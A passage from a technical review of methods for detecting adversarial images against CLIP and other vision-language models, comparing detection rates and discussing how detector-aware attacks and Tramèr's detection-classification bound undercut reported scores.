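Detection fell least for AutoAttack, which is unsurprising because AutoAttack includes a version of PGD. Flow went from the easiest attack to detect to the hardest. Under the normal model, its modest-looking drop in AUC means that the detector catches about two-thirds of Flow attacks at a 5% false positive rate, down from about 98%.

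Even so, this is better evidence about unknown attacks than A4D offers, because CW and Flow are different kinds of attack from PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far write that they chose settings such as the strength of smoothing over the graph by balancing detection performance against stability and speed, but it is unclear which attacks they used to measure that performance. If they used CW or Flow, those attacks also influenced the detector's settings.

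The CW images here were also probably easier to detect than those used to test A4D, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far required the wrong class to lead the runner-up by 10 in CLIP's scaled scores. At a scale of 100, that is a lead of 0.10 in cosine similarity, and it makes the wrong class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. An attacker who only wanted to change CLIP's answer could have stopped at a much smaller lead, leaving a weaker signal to detect.

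### Which features do the work?

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed groups of features and retrained the detector. They used CIFAR-10 and one encoder, with PGD attacks for both training and testing. The last column shows the share of attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate.

| Features | AUC (%) | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 94.69 | 74.10 |
| Category and residual | 95.29 | 76.45 |
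| Category and graph | 96.71 | 83.95 |
| Category and stability | 97.78 | 88.25 |
| Category, graph and residual | 97.18 | 86.55 |
| Category, graph and stability | 98.55 | 92.20 |
| All 43 features | 98.70 | 92.85 |

Two stability features add 14 points to the detection rate, more than the eight graph features do. Only the residuals measure distance from clean images as an anomaly detector would, and they add about two points to the category features and less than one to everything else. Because PGD is the training attack throughout, the table can't show which features help on unknown attacks.

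Measuring stability is also the slowest part, because CLIP has to encode three altered copies as well as the original. An image takes about 29 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 13 milliseconds for a version that uses only the original.

*TTP* (2025), short for Test-Time Padding, uses a similar signal without a trained detector network. It adds a fixed border to the image and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after. For an adversarial image, the border partly restores the attention pattern that the attack disrupted, so the embedding shifts differently than it would for a clean image. A single threshold on the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is meant to work for all models and datasets. If the image is flagged as adversarial, a second stage adjusts the border to help CLIP classify it correctly.

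Attacks don't always cause instability, though. In tests by Feinman and colleagues, long runs of BIM usually made a classifier's outputs steadier.

### When plain confidence does better

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler confidence detector, which uses only the highest softmax probability that CLIP gives any class. It needs no extra prompts, graph or trained network. It did far worse than the response profile on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with an AUC as low as 58.27% on CW. On Tiny-ImageNet it was often better. The table shows the Tiny-ImageNet results, with the AUC of the PGD-trained profile detector first and that of the confidence detector second.

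| Test attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 98.71 / 99.98 | 91.50 / 99.50 | 97.70 / 98.77 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.50 / 99.88 | 92.80 / 93.61 | 99.00 / 94.95 |
| Flow | 96.56 / 99.45 | 91.30 / 90.31 | 90.13 / 68.05 |
| AutoAttack | 99.81 / 99.96 | 92.20 / 96.99 | 97.61 / 95.27 |

Confidence outperforms the profile detector in eight of the 12 comparisons. It also does so in six of 15 on Tiny-ImageNet when the profile detector is trains and tested on the same attack. A high AUC on Tiny-ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the 70 prompts and 43 features are useful. The evidence for the profile comes from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and from its consistency. Its lowest cross-attack AUC is 90.13%, while confidence falls to 68.05% on one Tiny-ImageNet combination.

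The results probably differ between datasets because these attacks make CLIP overconfident. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and small, blurry images, so CLIP often has low confidence on clean images, and an attack that gives the wrong class a much higher score than the others stands out. STL-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, so CLIP is already confident about most clean images, and high confidence on an attacked image looks less unusual.

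### Distances between embeddings

Other detectors do without prompts and look only at where an image's embedding lies. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied four distance or density scores to vision-language models. Three of them, local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, come from the older detectors that used a classifier's layers. The fourth is the average distance from an embedding z to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean embeddings:

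kNN(z) = (1/k) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖

For CLIP, the batch has 128 images and k is 10. An earlier paper by the same five researchers, *GAD-VLP* (2025), applied the same four measures to the image embedding or to a joint embedding of image and text, according to Vashagh and Razavi-Far. *GeoDetect* adds a theory of why the measures should work.

The theory starts from the observation that these embeddings are anisotropic, which means that a few directions account for most of their variation. One way to measure this is the effective rank,

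exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread. Ten directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 10. If one direction has 91% and nine others have 1% each, it is about 1.6. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found lower values, after scaling, for vision-language models than for a conventional ResNet-50 classifier.

In such a space, a move in a direction where clean images rarely vary should stand out. Tests on one version of CLIP support this. Adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in the directions where clean images vary least, and the ten main directions of clean variation reconstructed them less accurately than clean embeddings. A4D instead uses the main direction of clean variation, but in the space of prompt similarities rather than the embedding space, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

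Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also present a theorem that adversarial embeddings are farther than clean ones, on average, from a random clean embedding. It assumes that clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface and that adversarial ones lie more than 3α from it. These conditions alone don't guarantee the result. For example, the centre of a circle is one radius from every point on the circle, while two random points on the circle are about 1.27 radii apart on average. CLIP's embeddings lie on a thin shell, so an attack that moved one inwards could similarly bring it closer to the others. The theorem therefore also depends on assumptions about which way attacks move embeddings, and the experiments are stronger support.

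### A perfect score, and a failure on the same images

With CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of at least 99.65% on all five classification datasets. On ImageNet, it detected 95% of one attack's images while wrongly flagging 1.62% of clean ones.

The attacks in this study target the embedding, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They don't have to produce a particular wrong class, so they can push the embedding far from its original position. A detector that measures an embedding's distance from clean ones therefore measures nearly the same quantity the attacks are designed to increase.

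Results from a second model, ALBEF, show how much this matters. ALBEF has an image encoder, a text encoder and a third encoder that fuses their outputs. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked either the image embedding or the fused one. The table gives the AUC on ImageNet in per cent.

| Score | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 98.60 | 51.92 |
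| Kernel density | 96.78 | 66.83 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 91.85 | 78.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.94 | 81.41 |

Detection with the nearest-neighbour score falls from nearly perfect to chance. The score uses the image encoder's output, and an attack on the fused embedding can apparently succeed without moving that output far from its neighbours. Detection with local intrinsic dimensionality falls less, probably because the detector computes it at several layers, including the fused one.

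The four scores also differ in how much they depend on attack examples. For local intrinsic dimensionality, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on clean and adversarial images made with the attack under test. They mixed all the images before splitting them, so an image and its adversarial copy could end up on different sides of the split. The other three scores use clean images as their reference. For these, the developer uses attack examples only to set the threshold, and the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC.

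This makes the nearest-neighbour score the closest thing so far to a clean-only detector built on CLIP. A developer could fix k in advance and set the threshold on clean images, without using any attacked ones. The theory also predicts whether attacked images should score higher or lower. It is not yet known how well such a detector would work on attacks against an ordinary classifier, which may move CLIP's embedding much less.

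### Training a new representation with CLIP's texts

According to Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the detector in *CLIP-guided adversarial example detection via latent mutual information* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2026) trains its own representation of images and uses CLIP's text embeddings to guide what that representation contains.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

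I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between an image and its representation is zero when the two are independent. If an image belongs to one of two equally likely classes, and its class can always be determined from the representation, then the representation carries one bit of information about the class. Training for high mutual information should therefore keep information about the image in the representation.

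*Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation* describes an older detector that trains autoencoders whose representations hardly change when an image changes slightly. It uses mutual information to make those representations more distinctive, and a small network maps them into the same space as the target classifier's output. If the classifier places an image at a different point in that space, the detector treats it as adversarial, because a small change to the image has changed the classifier's output but not the autoencoders' representations.

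CLIP's texts could supply the meaning that such a representation should preserve. But such a detector relies on newly trained networks, so its success wouldn't show that frozen CLIP is enough to detect attacks.

### Different targets, different numbers

It is tempting to line these detectors up by AUC and pick the highest. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Detector | What the attacker targeted | Use of attack examples | AUC (%) |
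|---|---|---|---|
| A4D | Four ordinary classifiers | Choosing prompts and how to combine them | 62.8–99.8 |
| Response profile | CLIP's class scores | Training on PGD | 90.1–99.8 |
| Highest class share | CLIP's class scores | Threshold only | 58.3–99.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | CLIP's image embedding | Threshold only | 99.7–100 |
| Nearest neighbours | ALBEF's fused embedding | Threshold only | 51.9–99.3 |

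The choice of target model can affect detection more than the choice of detector. With the same prompts and budget, A4D's AUC on BIM is 99.44% for images made to fool Wide-ResNet and 83.18% for images made to fool ConvNeXt-Tiny. The nearest-neighbour score on ALBEF also varies by attack, with a 47-point difference between two attacks on the same dataset.

Even the same measurement can give opposite results. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested a confidence score, which treats low confidence in every class as suspicious. On attacks against CLIP's image embedding, it did best on STL-10, with an AUC of 95.82%, and fell below chance on CIFAR-100. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests, confidence did worst on STL-10. CLIP's confidence probably falls when an attack moves an embedding away from everything familiar and rises when an attack moves it towards a wrong class.

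Detection scores also depend on what the attacker knows. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 100% on CIFAR-10 in *GeoDetect*. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison on the same dataset, where the attacker also optimised against the detector, it scored 73.5% on PGD.

Ranking the detectors fairly would require testing them all on the same images, some made to fool CLIP and others made to fool an ordinary classifier. The second group would be especially informative for the response profile and the nearest-neighbour score, which have so far been tested only against attacks on the same model the detector uses. For A4D, the attacks on CLIP would be more informative, because they could move an image's embedding a long way without bringing it any closer to the embedding of "An image with noise".

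## What do the detection rates mean if the attacker knows the detector?

In nearly all the tests so far, the attacker ignored the detector, even when the attack was unknown to the detector. CW and Flow are unknown to a detector trained on PGD, but both aim only to fool a classifier, whatever traces that leaves. A detector-aware attack tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. If a PGD-trained detector catches CW, the two attacks share some traces, but an attack might be able to succeed without leaving them.

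Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the developers trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its weights.

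### Why a public encoder matters

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which concerns text rather than images, assumes that attackers know the detector. It bases this assumption partly on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. It also notes that many detectors' designs or code are already public, and that attackers may be able to infer or steal the rest.

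Most of a CLIP-based detector is public, because anyone can download the encoder. Zhang and colleagues report that 0.15% of the fusion detector's weights are trainable, so an attacker who downloads CLIP has the other 99.85%. Even less of A4D is private. Krakover and colleagues list its ten prompts in their paper, which leaves a mean, a standard deviation and a weight for each prompt, plus a threshold. Of these 31 numbers, all but the threshold come from 200 clean images. For detectors like these, there may be little difference between an attacker with limited knowledge and one with perfect knowledge.

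An attacker who has the encoder may still be unable to evade the detector. The altered image must fool the classifier, stay within the budget and get a low detection score, and an image that does all three may not exist.

### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew about the detector could defeat every one. Five of the detectors made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than their developers believed even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

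Detectors that did well against an unaware attacker did not necessarily do well against one who knew about them. On handwritten digits, two detectors trained on attack examples caught about 98% of CW images. An attacker who took these detectors into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. The kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues was the most effective of the ten detectors on digits but useless on CIFAR-10.

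Their dropout detector was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner needed changes about five times as large to get past it on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see them. The detector looked fairly robust against their first detector-aware attack, catching 60% of the images, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed one of the ten detectors in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They had reported that attempts to bypass it either failed or required larger changes to the image. The detector looked for unusual activity in directions where clean images vary little, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues later found much the same pattern in CLIP's embeddings.

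All ten detectors predate CLIP, so these results don't prove that a CLIP-based detector would fail. But there is a more general reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection.

### What robust detection would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the classifier and detector as one system that either outputs a class or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it classifies that image correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every other image within ε of it. A system that rejects every image is not robust, because it doesn't classify the clean image.

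Tramèr proves that if such a system is robust on 90% of images at distance ε, it can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on at least 90% of images at ε/2. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. It passes the image to the system and uses the class that the system names, if any.
2. If the system rejects the image, it searches all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and uses the class of that one.

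Suppose ε is eight steps, and an attacker has changed each value in a picture of a dog by at most four. The search will find an image the system accepts, because the system accepts the original, which is within four steps of the attacked picture. Any image the search finds is also within four steps of the attacked picture, and so within eight of the original. Within that distance the system either rejects an image or answers "dog", so any image it accepts gives the right answer. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

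The search makes this classifier very slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to nine possible settings, so the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr therefore presents the result as a way to check claims rather than a way to build classifiers.

The check compares a detector's claim at ε with the best known classifier at ε/2. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data correctly classified about 79% of images under attacks of 4/255. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 therefore implies a slow classifier that is 11 points more accurate than the best known one. Tramèr sees no evidence that extra computation could produce such a gain, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and turning a detector into a classifier adds no data.

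The detection rates claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best one known. The table shows four of these detectors, which this report has already described. To estimate each detector's claimed accuracy, Tramèr subtracted its false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 100%.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
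|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (ℓ2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | at least 67% | 54% |

The same check applies to the nearest-neighbour score on CLIP, which had an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10. If that held for every change within 8/255, a slow classifier built from CLIP would be about as accurate under attacks of 4/255 as CLIP is on clean images. That would be remarkable for an encoder not trained to resist attacks. More likely, the score separates clean images from the attacks in the test, but not from every image an attacker could make.

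### How far the argument reaches

Tramèr's result concerns the worst-case image within the perturbation budget, so it doesn't contradict a developer who claims only to detect PGD as people usually run it. Most of the 14 papers tested fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance.

It also doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. A very high detection rate could be a breakthrough, and researchers might yet find a way to use extra computation to improve robustness. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, because the best classifiers of 2021 are no longer the right baseline.

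The proof needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The max-norm and the Euclidean norm do, but the usual measure for an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. Tramèr left out detectors whose only reported result was an AUC, because a single AUC doesn't give the false positive rate that the calculation needs.

Detection may still have an advantage over classification. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to changes up to ε. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one classifier is provably right on 39% of images at 4/255, and one detector achieves 37% at 8/255. The option to reject an image seems to help against changes up to twice as large, but these rates are far below the 99% often reported in detection papers.

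### Detector-aware tests on CLIP

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, which classifies an image by its similarities to 70 everyday prompts, against an attacker who knows the detector. They also tested the four distance and density scores from *GeoDetect*. The table gives AUC in per cent. The ordinary results are for ViT-B/16, with detectors trained on the attack being tested.

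| Dataset and attack | Response profile, ordinary | Response profile, detector-aware | Four geometry scores, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.87 | 82.4 | 68.4–74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 99.59 | 78.6 | 66.8–70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 99.91 | 76.9 | 61.7–65.1 |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.02 | 86.0 | 67.0–78.4 |
| STL-10, CW | 98.23 | 81.4 | 64.8–76.2 |
| STL-10, Flow | 99.48 | 84.1 | 62.7–71.1 |

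Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that their detector "retains substantial discrimination", which is a fair description of how well it ranks adversarial images above clean ones. But the loss is severe for someone who has to set a threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the drop in AUC from 98.87% to 82.4% means that the detector catches about 37% of attacks instead of about 94% at a 5% false positive rate.

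The attacker's knowledge may not account for the whole drop, because the two tests differ in other ways. The paper lists the encoder as ViT-B/16-quickgelu for the detector-aware test but only as ViT-B/16 for the ordinary one. It doesn't report results for ordinary attacks in the detector-aware setup, or specify whether the detector was trained on images from ordinary or detector-aware attacks.

The lead over the geometry scores is also uncertain. Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated separate images for each detector, so a higher AUC could mean a better detector or an attack less suited to evading it. They barely describe the detector-aware step and don't report how often the images still fooled CLIP. As the dropout case shows, a stronger attack could lower the figures considerably.

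Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran their own detector-aware tests on matching photographs with captions. Their attacker knew the model and the score, but not the exact clean images that the detector used for comparison. The table gives AUC in per cent for attacks on the image embedding, first for attacks that ignore the detector and then for attacks that take it into account.

| CLIP encoder and dataset | Nearest neighbours | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
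|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Flickr30k | 99.99 → 67.82 | 98.45 → 83.81 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 99.97 → 74.47 | 99.54 → 93.14 |
| ViT-B/16, Flickr30k | 100 → 61.16 | 99.37 → 31.56 |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 100 → 68.44 | 99.98 → 83.82 |

The nearest-neighbour results don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' claim that their method is robust in this setting. Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 61% catches only about one attack in nine at a 5% false positive rate. Local intrinsic dimensionality does better in three of the four cases but falls well below chance in the fourth.

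Some of their other results show that the detector-aware attack wasn't as strong as it could have been. On ALBEF's fused embedding with Flickr30k, the AUC for local intrinsic dimensionality rose from 74.26% to 89.83% when the attacker took the detector into account. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the original attack, so the worst-case AUC there is 74.26% or lower. All these detector-aware figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how well the detectors perform against an attacker who knows them.

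For the other two CLIP detectors, no comparison is available because Zhang and colleagues report no detector-aware test and the main text on A4D contains none either. Krakover and colleagues call A4D "completely black-box" because it needs no access to the classifier. The term does not mean that A4D withstands an attacker who has access to the detector.

### Is a detector still useful against ordinary attackers?

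Many attackers may run standard software and never learn that a detector exists, and the ordinary detection rates apply to them. If nine in ten attacks came from such attackers, and the response-profile detector caught 94% of those and 37% of the rest, it would catch about 88% overall.

That mix may not last. Attackers who fail have a reason to look for better methods, and once somebody publishes a detector-aware attack, others can run it without understanding the detector. The reply is strongest where attackers have little to gain or can't learn whether an image got through.

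Keeping the detector secret gave little protection in Carlini and Wagner's tests. On images of digits, an attack prepared on a copy of the dropout detector, trained on different data, worked against the original 90% of the time. When the changes to the images were 15% larger, it worked 98% of the time.

Attackers can also try more than once. If a detector catches 94% of attacks and the outcomes are independent, someone who submits ten adversarial images has about a 46% chance of getting at least one through. A service could block anyone after one flagged image, but at a 5% false positive rate it would also block about 64% of honest users who upload 20 photographs.

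### What should an evaluation report?

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing with strong iterative attacks on more than one dataset, releasing the code, and reporting the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Under the normal model, the response-profile detector's 82.4% AUC corresponds to catching about 16% of attacks at that false positive rate.

A detector-aware test is also essential. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about moving detectors from one network to another, uses such attacks for its final evaluation. The results in this section suggest several things to report with the test:

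- what the attacker knows, including the encoder, the prompts, the trained weights and the threshold
- the perturbation budget, and how often the images fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time
- ordinary and detector-aware results for the same encoder, images and trained detector
- results for more than one detector-aware attack, with an explanation of any case in which the detector does better against an attacker who knows it

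Tramèr also asks for the share of images on which the classifier and detector together are robust. Developers could then compare a detector directly with a classifier at half the perturbation budget. Reporting this share for the fusion detector would require naming the target classifier and measuring its errors on clean faces.
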